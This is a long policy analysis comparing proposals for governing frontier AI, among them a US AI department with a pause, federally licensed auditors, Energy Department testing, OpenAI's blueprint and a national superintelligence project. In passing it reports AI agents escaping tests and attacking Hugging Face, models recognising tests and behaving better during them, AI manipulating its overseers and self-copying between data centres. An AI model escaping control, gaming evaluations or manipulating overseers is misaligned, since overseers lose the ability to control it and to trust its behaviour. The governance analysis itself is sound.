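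Companies would then have to wait for their charters. In 2006 Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security six months to write security rules for chemical plants, and the department took about that long. Seven years after the law passed, the Government Accountability Office estimated that reviewing the plants' roughly 3,000 security plans would take another seven to nine years. The queue for charters should be much shorter, because far fewer companies train frontier models. But each application could be harder to judge, because officials know how to secure a tank of chlorine, while even the developers of AI systems do not fully understand them.

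These delays are a large part of the case for pausing first. Lifland and colleagues think AI that can replace the best human researchers will more likely than not arrive in 2027. The department would have rules by then only on the fastest timetable. Without a pause, the systems it was supposed to prevent might exist before it opened. The drawback of a pause is that American companies would stop their most advanced work for an unknown period, while foreign ones could continue.

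Requiring the department to be fully staffed could extend the pause indefinitely if read literally, because most government offices have vacancies. But if the secretary can declare the department ready, a president who wants to end the pause could open the department with a small staff and weak rules. Congress could avoid both outcomes by listing which posts must be filled and which tests must exist.

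The condition would also change how companies lobby. An industry that dislikes a regulator usually gains when Congress cuts the regulator's budget or the Senate refuses to confirm its head, as Senate Republicans did for two years with the consumer bureau. Under this bill, frontier developers would lose from such delays, because they could not resume advanced work until the department was running. They would have equally good reason to support its funding and to press for easy rules. People who wanted a permanent halt might prefer that the department never became ready.

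### The duty to seek agreements abroad

The bill would make it US policy to prevent superintelligence worldwide, through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. The new department would have to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence. Diplomats would presumably lead the talks, while the department's scientists worked out what a ban should cover and how countries could check each other's compliance. The United States divided the work this way in the 2015 nuclear negotiations with Iran, where Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz, a nuclear physicist, settled many technical questions with the head of Iran's atomic agency.

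Even if a law obliges officials to pursue an agreement, it cannot make another government accept one, and a court would be unlikely to tell a president how hard to negotiate. The day before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. A secretary serving under him could fulfill the duty by holding a few meetings.

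Cappelletti reports that Sanders argues that if Ronald Reagan could negotiate nuclear arms control with Mikhail Gorbachev, American leaders can negotiate with China now. But the treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 required both countries to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, whereas the bill would stop American developers before China had agreed to anything. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory pause in the US without an international agreement.

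Biological weapons are a closer parallel. President Nixon unilaterally ended the American programme in 1969, which helped bring about the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme, and there were no treaty inspectors who might have found out. Acting first may have made the agreement easier to reach, but it did not make the Soviet Union comply. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which would be a more modest start than a ban.

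### Support and prospects in Congress

Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said "we shouldn’t be playing such games" with a technology that could turn out extremely well or extremely badly. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thinks the present course will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Their support matters because the bill would restrain the companies they work for, but it does not show how many of their colleagues agree. The environmental group Food & Water Watch has started a petition for the bill (*Congress*, undated).

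The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse their ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, wants "a more measured approach", although he too has called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping.

The Associated Press gave the bill "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. Neither chamber had passed the bill, H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate, by early December. Members elected in the November midterms take their seats in January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Sanders could do so, since his term runs until January 2031. Until Trump leaves office in January 2029, even a more sympathetic Congress would need either his support or a two-thirds majority in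 both chambers to override his veto.

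## Other national designs: regulators, outside auditors and government projects

Other AI bills in Congress would give the work to existing agencies or to private auditors with a federal licence, rather than create a department. The two most detailed have sponsors from both parties. OpenAI, a group of Dartmouth students and a British think tank have also published designs. Some people in national security want the government to take charge of building superintelligence.

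### Private auditors with a federal licence

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. They wanted comments on the 269-page text before introducing a bill (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). The draft would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, permanent in law. CAISI would get $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and could pay experts above the normal civil service scale (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*). It would evaluate models and write voluntary standards, but private auditors (called "independent verification organisations" in the draft) would do most of the checking.

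A developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework setting out how it assesses catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and decides whether to use a model internally or release it. The developer would then hire an auditor licensed by CAISI. The auditor would check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough, and report to CAISI. These auditors would have a legal right to the material they need, whereas METR could examine Anthropic's research only because the company invited it.

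If an auditor found a violation, it could refer the case to the attorney general. Federal and state attorneys general could ask a court for an injunction, but they would have to show that the company had broken the law, and a judge would decide whether it had to stop. If a model proved dangerous even though its developer had followed an approved framework, CAISI would have no clear power to intervene.

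Fines could reach $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which is less than 2% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. Companies would also have to report a critical safety incident to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatened imminent death or serious injury. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice its escaped agents, so if the 15 days ran from the incident, the company would have had perhaps a day or two left to file.

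The revenue threshold would exempt some serious developers from the audits. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. A company like that could train a very powerful model without having to hire an auditor.

Companies would also choose and pay their own auditors. This arrangement has failed in European medical regulation. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while TÜV Rheinland, a German firm it paid, certified its quality controls. TÜV announced its inspections in advance, so the company's staff could hide the silicone, and they did. French courts later found TÜV negligent. The American draft would protect auditors from claims over losses caused by models they had audited, which removes one reason to be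 thorough. But without that protection, few firms might agree to audit a technology that could cause more damage than any insurer would cover. CAISI could still revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or used obsolete methods.

Outside auditing has advanced further in practice than most of the other ideas in the draft. In September, California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trump's voluntary accord also commits signatories to hiring external auditors and having an independent committee review the findings.

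The draft would override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use AI. Developers would benefit from one set of rules, and audit firms would gain customers legally required to hire them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a safety group that thinks the plan does too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

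### Government testing before release

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have the government test models itself. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Hawley introduced that September, would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold for the Sanders–Casar pause. The department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it has classified computers and staff who can recognise when a model is giving useful advice on building a bomb.

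Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. This duty would begin when a company takes steps to start a training run, so officials could examine a system long before its release, including while the company used it internally. But the government would then hold copies of the most valuable weights, and spies could try to steal them from the government as well as from the developer.

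A company that refused to take part could not release its model and would owe a penalty of at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. But the bill sets no score that a model must reach, so a company that cooperated fully could legally release a model that had done badly in every test. The energy secretary could then only ask Congress for new powers or hope that the company would delay the release out of embarrassment.

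Under the bill, the department would also help Congress judge whether AI might reach superintelligence or escape human control. If superintelligence seemed likely, the department would propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization". The bill sets a lower bar for superintelligence than usual. A system qualifies if it matches people at most tasks, can work alone for long periods and might be able to modify itself to escape control.

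The energy secretary would also have 360 days from the bill becoming law to recommend a permanent system of oversight. The plan would cover licensing and the monitoring of chips and cloud computing, and could propose a new agency, so the bill might eventually lead to something like a ministry. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The two senators have no obvious commercial interest in the bill, though both have built much of their national profile by confronting technology companies. Their 2023 proposal for an independent body to license advanced models would have gone further than this bill.

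OpenAI also wants compulsory testing, but would not require companies to act on the results. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026), a blueprint for federal law, proposes that CAISI, once it has enough expertise, evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI would recommend changes, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

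OpenAI's concern about delay is reasonable, because CAISI is small, developers update their models often, and a long queue could hold back useful products. American drug law similarly lets a company begin an early trial 30 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objects. But the FDA can halt a trial at any time, while CAISI could not halt a release. OpenAI's deadline would also give developers a reason to want a weak CAISI, since an underfunded centre would not delay their releases. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, by contrast, a slow start for the department would prolong the pause.

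The blueprint covers more of the work inside companies. Certified outside assessors would periodically examine internal deployments and progress towards AI that improves itself, and send their findings to CAISI. The incident-reporting duty is narrower: it covers incidents involving "deployed models". If agents running an unreleased model escaped from a test, their developer might not have to report it.

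OpenAI has a lot to gain from its plan. It wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. It also wants tighter chip export controls, which would mainly slow its Chinese competitors. The plan would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems without a recognised safety evaluation, which favours companies that can get one quickly. OpenAI writes that no single lab should decide the pace of AI development, yet its plan would leave each release decision to the developer.

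Events in September partly supported both OpenAI and its critics. On 25 September the company paused training of its most capable models, and three days later it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. No regulator had forced it to do either. But the next day the *New York Times* reported that staff had warned of lax supervision of model tests, and that executives had dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases.

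Voluntary restraint can also expose companies to lawsuits. Lau and colleagues describe a proposed class action by four paying users of AI chatbots, who claim that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI broke antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for legal certainty for companies that work together on safety. A government order to slow down would protect companies better, but CAISI could not issue one under the blueprint.

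### The bills in Congress

On 23 July Obernolte introduced part of his draft as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. The bill keeps the audits, incident reports and risk assessments, and its requirements depend on a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on keeping models contained (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The House Science Committee had advanced Obernolte's separate bill to put CAISI into law in June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

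Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. Shortly after Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that its sponsors asked congressional leaders for a vote in September, arguing that recent break-ins by AI agents had shown that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". The bill had no timetable at that point, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the bill would need broad support from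 both parties.

Some senators were considering a stronger power to stop releases. A draft bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). But by 29 September, talks between the Commerce Committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled. Cruz said the committee could take up a bill only after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Around the same time, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

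Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Hawley–Blumenthal bill had become law by early December. Like the Sanders–Casar bill, both will lapse in January unless Congress acts first.

### An agency that regulates only deployment

*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by Verma, Salha and other student fellows at Dartmouth College, proposes a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Companies could develop any system without permission, but would need the agency's certification to release it. The students hope this would keep research moving and avoid weakening the United States in its competition with other countries.

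The agency would sort systems into three tiers by how people use them. Chatbots and writing assistants would mainly have to disclose what they are and what their limits are. Systems that help decide who gets a job, loan or place at university would need bias tests, annual audits and a person to make the final decision. Systems in the highest tier, including those for medical diagnosis, predictive policing and autonomous weapons, would need approval from a Pre-Deployment Review Board of scientists, lawyers, ethicists and other experts. The agency could suspend, recall or ban systems even in the lowest tier. At one point the students write that the board would evaluate every system before certification, which would be far more work than reviewing only the top tier.

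Sorting by use works for a résumé scanner but less well for a frontier model, which can write emails, screen job applicants and suggest diagnoses. If its developer sold it as a consumer chatbot, it would fall into the lightest tier, whatever else it could do. A superintelligence that its developer used only for internal research would not need certification. Many of the incidents in 2026 happened while companies were testing their systems, before any release that this agency would have reviewed.

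The proposal combines a ministry with an independent regulator. A "Secretary of AI" would lead the agency, which would be insulated from short-term political pressure as the Federal Reserve is. But members of the Review Board would serve only two to four years, while Fed governors serve fourteen, so a president could choose most or all of the board in one term. The students also want both the Senate and the House to confirm members, although the Constitution gives the House no part in confirming senior federal officials. They accept that no arrangement can keep out lobbying completely.

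### A British watchdog on the government

The British think tank Policy Exchange focused on whether the government itself is ready. Its report *Government in the Age of Superintelligence* (De Minckwitz, 2025) argues that Britain's political and regulatory structures are badly suited to the speed of technological change. City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department* describes the report's two main proposed institutions. An Office for Superintelligence would give public bodies expert guidance and audit how well the government is preparing. A "superintelligence council", made up of a dedicated AI minister from every department, would write rolling five- and ten-year plans.

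De Minckwitz modelled the office on the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which publishes independent forecasts of the economy and the public finances. The OBR cannot block a budget, but ignoring it can damage a minister. In September 2022 Chancellor Kwasi Kwarteng announced large tax cuts without an OBR forecast. Investors sold British government bonds, and Kwarteng lost his job three weeks later. A bad report from an Office for Superintelligence could embarrass ministers, but markets would not react so quickly if ministers ignored the office.

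The office would get its information from government departments, and neither it nor the council could stop a developer. Their value would be in making other parts of government prepare. For example, a health minister might plan for AI that diagnoses patients, and a defence minister for AI-assisted cyberattacks. If the council learned that a company was close to superintelligence, its members would still need Parliament to pass a law before they could halt the work.

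The plan's supporters were mostly political insiders. William Hague, a former Conservative leader, wrote the foreword, and de Minckwitz was once chief of staff to Oliver Dowden, the former deputy prime minister, who endorsed the plan. New councils and offices would create more jobs for people with their experience. Policy Exchange has traditionally not published a list of its donors, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them have a stake in AI. Kanishka Narayan, now Britain's AI minister, also endorsed the plan before joining the government. His job puts one minister in charge of AI strategy, which is simpler than having an AI minister in every department.

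### A project under government control

All these designs either leave companies to build AI or say little about who should build it. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) examine how the US government could run a single national project. The brothers, who lead the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year on the question and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including researchers at frontier laboratories and former intelligence officers. In 2024, a congressional commission on China had already recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI.

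Their main argument is security. They believe Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer, so an American breakthrough could help China before it helped the United States. A national project could put the work in remote, well-guarded data centres and combine it with counterintelligence. The project could not be secret, because its data centres would use too much energy to hide. The brothers expect China to speed up its own work and try to sabotage the American project.

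They would probably give oversight to the Energy Department, with help from intelligence and defence agencies. But most of the specialists they asked, including some in government, doubted that officials could manage frontier research day to day. The brothers therefore propose a public-private partnership, well short of full nationalisation, in which companies supply most of the technical expertise. The department would supervise at a high level and closely monitor security, whether researchers can control the AI, and who gives the orders. Bostrom has compared a national project with open global investment, in which companies keep developing AI and investors worldwide can buy shares.

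Money is one reason for involving companies. In 2025 the largest data-centre operators were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure, mostly for AI. The brothers put that at almost 20% of annual US discretionary spending, and think a secure national project would cost significantly more. Taxpayers paid the full cost of the original Manhattan Project, which was about $2 billion, or over $30 billion in today's money.

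The brothers would let private investors fund much of the work and share the profits from any models the project could sell securely. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI, which investors have less reason to support. Its funding would be "no-year" money, which does not expire at the end of the budget year. That would protect the project from budget fights, but the brothers acknowledge that Congress would give up some control. The profit-sharing would also create a conflict of interest, because investors would earn more if officials decided a model was safe to sell.

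The hardest part is deciding who may give a superintelligence orders, because a political appointee with a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history. The brothers start from the nuclear chain of command, in which several people approve major decisions and operators may decide only a narrow range of things alone. But someone in charge of a nuclear weapon mainly decides where to aim and whether to launch, while a person using a superintelligence could ask it for almost anything. The project would therefore need a way to check the instructions themselves.

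The AI might also manipulate the people in charge of it. If tests showed that a model was highly persuasive, the brothers would not let anyone on the project use it alone. The oversight team would talk directly to researchers instead of relying on their managers, and researchers would have a duty to report problems. The brothers also want a way to halt development if there is a serious security breach, if researchers doubt they can control the next system, or if oversight is failing. They do not settle who would order a halt.

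The officials running a project have reasons to keep it going. From 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission made nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Congress broke up the commission in 1974, partly because critics thought it was too close to the industry to regulate it properly. The Energy Department, which later took over much of the commission's work, could face the same conflict if it supervised a national AI project while testing private models under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

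Much of the brothers' evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and they have redacted parts of the text, so readers cannot check some of their strongest claims about espionage. Their firm has also advised the US government on AI risk, and a national project would increase demand for such advice. The largest developers could benefit too, since they would be the natural partners and might be the only companies able to take part.

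### How the designs handle the five tasks

| | Learning what developers do | Permitting or stopping work | Owning or directing it | Reaching developers abroad | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Audits and incident reports go to CAISI | A court, if a developer breaks the law | No | Standards coalitions that exclude China unless it meets trade rules | Courts; CAISI can revoke auditors' licences |
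| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department gets code, data and weights on request | Bars release only if a developer does not cooperate | No, but the department would study nationalisation | Covers foreign systems on the US market | Yearly updates to Congress; ends after seven years |
| OpenAI blueprint | CAISI tests; outside assessors examine internal use | The developer decides | No | Export controls and cooperation between safety institutes | Developers publish findings and their response |
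| Dartmouth agency | Applications for certification | The agency can refuse or withdraw certification, but cannot stop development | No | Foreign systems need certification for US release | Congress; board members need confirmation |
| Policy Exchange plan | Audits of government, not developers | No | No | No specific power | The watchdog reports on government readiness |
| National project | Officials talk directly to the project's researchers | Project leaders, for their own work | Yes, with private partners | Spying and sabotage; possibly technology for checking treaties | Several people approve major decisions; Congress supplies part of the money |

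## Arguments for and against putting one department in charge

The Sanders–Casar bill would put most AI oversight under one secretary, while the rival designs divide it among agencies, courts and private auditors. The United States has tried both approaches with other dangers. It merged 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security after the September 11 attacks, and it split a nuclear agency in two in 1974.

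### What one department could do better

*We need a Department of AI* (Orynbayev, 2026) argued for a department on 3 October, when Trump was considering a single "AI czar". Orynbayev was deputy prime minister of Kazakhstan during the 2008 financial crisis, and his argument is mainly economic. Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft invested $400 billion in data centres in 2025, so American growth now depends partly on confidence in AI. Incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, damage that confidence, and a single official can do little to prevent more of them. Orynbayev therefore wants a fully staffed department with its own arm's-length agencies. The department would set rules before a model's launch, then audit companies and fine them if necessary. Its civil servants would know the companies well enough to draft new laws quickly.

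One person is clearly too few for this work. But Orynbayev's warning that another incident could drive away large numbers of investors is speculative. He also does not explain why the staff should be in a new department rather than in a larger version of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Whether a new department would be better depends on what centralisation would add.

A single department might make better use of scarce AI experts. Few people can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous, and most of them work for developers, which pay far more than the roughly $200,000 maximum for most federal civil servants. If ten agencies each hire their own experts, none may have enough to test a model properly. But AI experts also need to work with people who understand the harm a model could do, such as the Energy Department's weapons designers and the FDA's medical reviewers. If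 a new department took the best AI staff from those agencies, the agencies would be less able to handle AI in their own fields.

A single department would also make it clearer who is responsible. When several bodies share a task, each can leave it to the others, and companies may be able to choose the most lenient. In March 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its charter so that the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency, became its main regulator. Countrywide was close to collapse within a year, and Congress later abolished the office. An AI developer that needed a charter from one department could not choose its regulator in this way.

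But a minister who will get the blame for every accident also has a reason to play down early warnings. Britain's agriculture ministry was responsible for both farmers' incomes and food safety. For years its ministers assured the public that beef was safe, until the government admitted in March 1996 that mad cow disease had probably spread to people.

In an emergency, one person can usually decide faster than a committee. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission struggled to agree on evacuation advice. A presidential inquiry recommended replacing them with a single administrator. President Carter kept the commission but gave its chair authority to act alone in emergencies. An AI system that was copying itself between data centres could leave officials even less time. But an agency with the authority to act quickly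 may not do so. The Federal Aviation Administration could have grounded the 737 MAX on the day of the second crash, but did so three days later, after China, the European Union and many other countries had acted.

Foreign governments might also prefer to deal with one department, because in October Rubio and the White House gave them different impressions of whether the Super Intelligence Force was considering regulation. Congress faced a similar problem with trade in 1962 and created a special negotiator, because many members thought the State Department conceded too much to please allies.

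A dedicated department can still lose control of the issue it was created to handle. Britain set up a Department for Exiting the European Union in July 2016, but Prime Minister Theresa May relied on her own adviser for much of the negotiating. Two of the department's three secretaries resigned, and it closed in January 2020. Foreign negotiators care most about whether the head of government will stand by what a minister has promised.

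### What a merger costs

Setting up a department is cheap compared with what companies spend on AI. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, estimated in 2019 that a new department costs about £15 million in its first year, plus up to £34 million in lost productivity while staff adjust. The more serious problem is that office moves, pay scales and computer systems take up the time of the people responsible for preventing a disaster.

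The US Department of Homeland Security is the most ambitious recent example. It combined 22 agencies with about 170,000 staff, and Congress hoped this would help them share what they knew about terrorists. But the FBI and CIA, which held most of that intelligence, stayed outside. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which had answered directly to the president, became part of a department mainly concerned with terrorism. The agency handled Hurricane Katrina so badly in 2005 that Congress gave it back some of its independence the following year. The Government Accountability Office put the merger on its list of high-risk programmes in 2003, and parts of the department's management were still on the list twenty years later.

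An AI department would have far fewer people to merge, so the disruption should be smaller. But the department could easily repeat the mistake made with the FBI and CIA. If the Energy Department kept its classified laboratories and the Federal Trade Commission kept its power to demand documents, the new secretary would be responsible for AI without controlling some of the best ways to find out about it.

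### Delay and pressure on what models may say

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposes a department. In a talk in Austin in November, he argued that requiring it to approve every model would slow the United States down and let officials put pressure on what AI can say. *The Federal Dept of AI?* (Sundance, 2026), a post by a conservative blogger, summarizes the talk. Sacks's venture capital firm has invested in AI companies, so he has a financial interest in light regulation.

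In June, Sacks put America's lead over China at six to nine months and warned that an "FDA for AI" could lose that lead, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting an application. If an AI department took that long, the delay would exceed the lead Sacks described.

Requiring approval before release mainly delays sales. The company could continue its research in the meantime, perhaps slowed a little by the lost revenue. Requiring approval before training would slow research directly. This kind of control would do the most to prevent superintelligence, and people who think superintelligence is too dangerous to build would welcome the delay.

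Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, prefers something closer to bank supervision. In a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he pointed out that AI products change too often for one-by-one approval to be practical. Bank examiners look at how the whole business operates and give it formal lists of problems to fix. For AI, private verifiers could do this under a government charter. This would cause less delay, but companies may be slow to fix what examiners find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings.

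Ball gives superintelligence an 80–90% chance of arriving within 20 years, but thinks it is too early for ambitious rules because nobody knows yet what the technology or the industry will look like, and early rules are hard to undo. Congress might set up a department to stop AI from escaping human control and find later that a few extremely rich companies were the greater danger. Ball said this before the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, which make waiting look riskier. He already supported some early measures, including transparency requirements and whistleblower protection, because they would help in almost any future.

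Sacks's worry about speech is plausible, since a developer that needs a charter might change a chatbot's answers after an informal complaint from an official. In 2024 the Supreme Court heard a similar claim from the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, which said the former head of New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it. The justices ruled unanimously that such coercion, if proved, would violate the First Amendment.

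Officials can also apply this kind of pressure without a department. In July 2025, while Sacks was working at the White House, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. Congress could limit the danger by restricting a new department to testing for risks such as weapons, hacking and loss of control, and by forbidding it to consider a model's political slant.

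### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery, because officials depend on an industry for information and sometimes for their next job, and each decision matters far more to the companies than to any member of the public. An agency that deals with only one industry is especially exposed to capture. Between 1950 and 1974, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airlines' routes and fares, received 79 applications from companies to start a major airline and approved none. An AI department could protect today's frontier developers in the same way if it made charters too expensive for newcomers.

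Ball expects people whose jobs AI threatens to capture a central AI regulator and use it to protect themselves, leaving it less attention for catastrophic risks. His examples include laws against AI mental-health services, rules on AI in screenwriting and disputes over copyright. But no central AI regulator was involved in any of these, so such groups can evidently get results without one.

Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission a conflict of interest by law. According to the NRC's *Our History*, the 1954 Atomic Energy Act required the commission both to encourage private nuclear power and to protect the public from radiation, and the commission tried to keep people safe without "excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry". During the 1960s, a growing number of critics argued that its rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant location were too weak. Hearings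 on emergency cooling systems in 1972 revealed that some of the commission's own experts also had doubts. The congressional committee that oversaw the commission strongly supported nuclear power, so it was unlikely to correct the problem.

According to the NRC, by 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted one agency to promote it and another to regulate it. Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the NRC and the Energy Department, write that most of the non-regulatory work went to a new research agency, which became part of the Energy Department in October 1977. Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog, quotes a history that calls the research agency "an awkward conglomerate of competing interests".

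The NRC (2014) credited the separation with making nuclear oversight credible, though it is not a neutral source. The Three Mile Island accident happened only four years after the split, so independence did not immediately make the regulator competent. But the old commission's conflict of interest is already common in AI. Kazakhstan's ministry writes rules for AI while trying to build an AI industry, and the Super Intelligence Force has to keep the United States ahead as well as protect Americans' interests.

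### Whether AI would make officials better at the job

A department that oversees superintelligence would probably use advanced AI itself. Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, thinks AI could make government agencies better at gathering information, reasoning, making decisions and remembering them. It could also make their decisions easier for outsiders to examine. With AI, the department might be able to check months of a developer's test records in a day.

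The economist James Broughel (2026) thinks the main problem is officials' incentives, which AI would not change, as he writes in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*. An agency that had already made up its mind could use AI to write a more convincing justification. Caputo calls this "scrutability theater" in his reply.

Broughel's main example is the public comment process for new federal rules. Agencies that ignore an important comment may lose in court. When the Government Accountability Office surveyed 52 programme offices, almost all said comments had led to some substantive changes. A detailed comment used to take expert knowledge and often a lawyer's time, so officials could assume the sender had something at stake. Now anyone can produce one with AI. Fake comments were a problem even before chatbots. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments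 on a 2017 internet rule were fabricated. If officials respond by discounting all comments, people with real knowledge will have less reason to write.

Large companies can also send an agency so much technical material that nobody else has the resources to take part. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this "information capture". An AI department would be especially vulnerable because the companies it regulated would have the best tools for producing such material.

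Caputo agrees that legal reforms are probably necessary, but he thinks Congress, the courts and the public could use AI to check what agencies do. That would work best if their systems were about as good as the department's. A congressional committee using a public model would be at a disadvantage against officials and companies with access to unreleased models.

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are more sceptical in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. They compare large language models to markets and bureaucracies, as ways of organising relations between people, and do not expect AGI to create a bureaucracy free of human politics. They also reject the idea that such models are becoming self-motivated agents. The agents that escaped from tests in 2026 count against that view, but people will still argue over what an agency should do even if AI does much of its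 work.

### Turnover and one point of failure

Ministers change often, and so do their priorities. The Canadian MP Michael Barrett asked how his country could protect AI oversight from changes of minister and cabinet, according to the parliamentary record at openparliament.ca. Some ministries disappear. Britain created a Department for Innovation, Universities and Skills in June 2007 and merged it into another department two years later. American departments are harder to abolish because that takes an act of Congress, but a president can still severely weaken one. In March 2025 Trump ordered officials to start closing the Education Department, which was already cutting its staff by about half. A task force is even less secure, since the next president can end it by signing an order.

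Centralisation also makes a single theft or mistake more damaging. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, which kept these files for most federal agencies. A department that held model weights and reports of security flaws from every frontier developer would be an even more attractive target. The department could reduce the risk by testing models on the developers' own computers and keeping no copies.

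A second regulator may also catch what the first one misses. For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. University researchers found in 2014 that the cars polluted more on the road, and California's air regulator worked with federal officials on the case until the company confessed the next year. AI models can also recognise some tests and behave better during them, so a second team with different methods may be worth the duplication.

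### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government had no AI department when it used its power as a customer to punish Anthropic, a frontier developer, in February 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

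According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then told Anthropic on 24 February that it had three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either treat it as a danger to national security, labelling it a supply-chain risk and shutting it out of government work, or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it comply.

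Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, threatening to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if the company did not cooperate. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. Agencies began cutting off Claude the same day. The next day the NRC, whose members serve fixed terms to protect their independence, turned down a request to use Claude because of the ban.

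The law that Hegseth cited lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if an adversary might sabotage them. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, who now helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. He wrote it after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. Two days later he emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to say they were "very close" on a contract.

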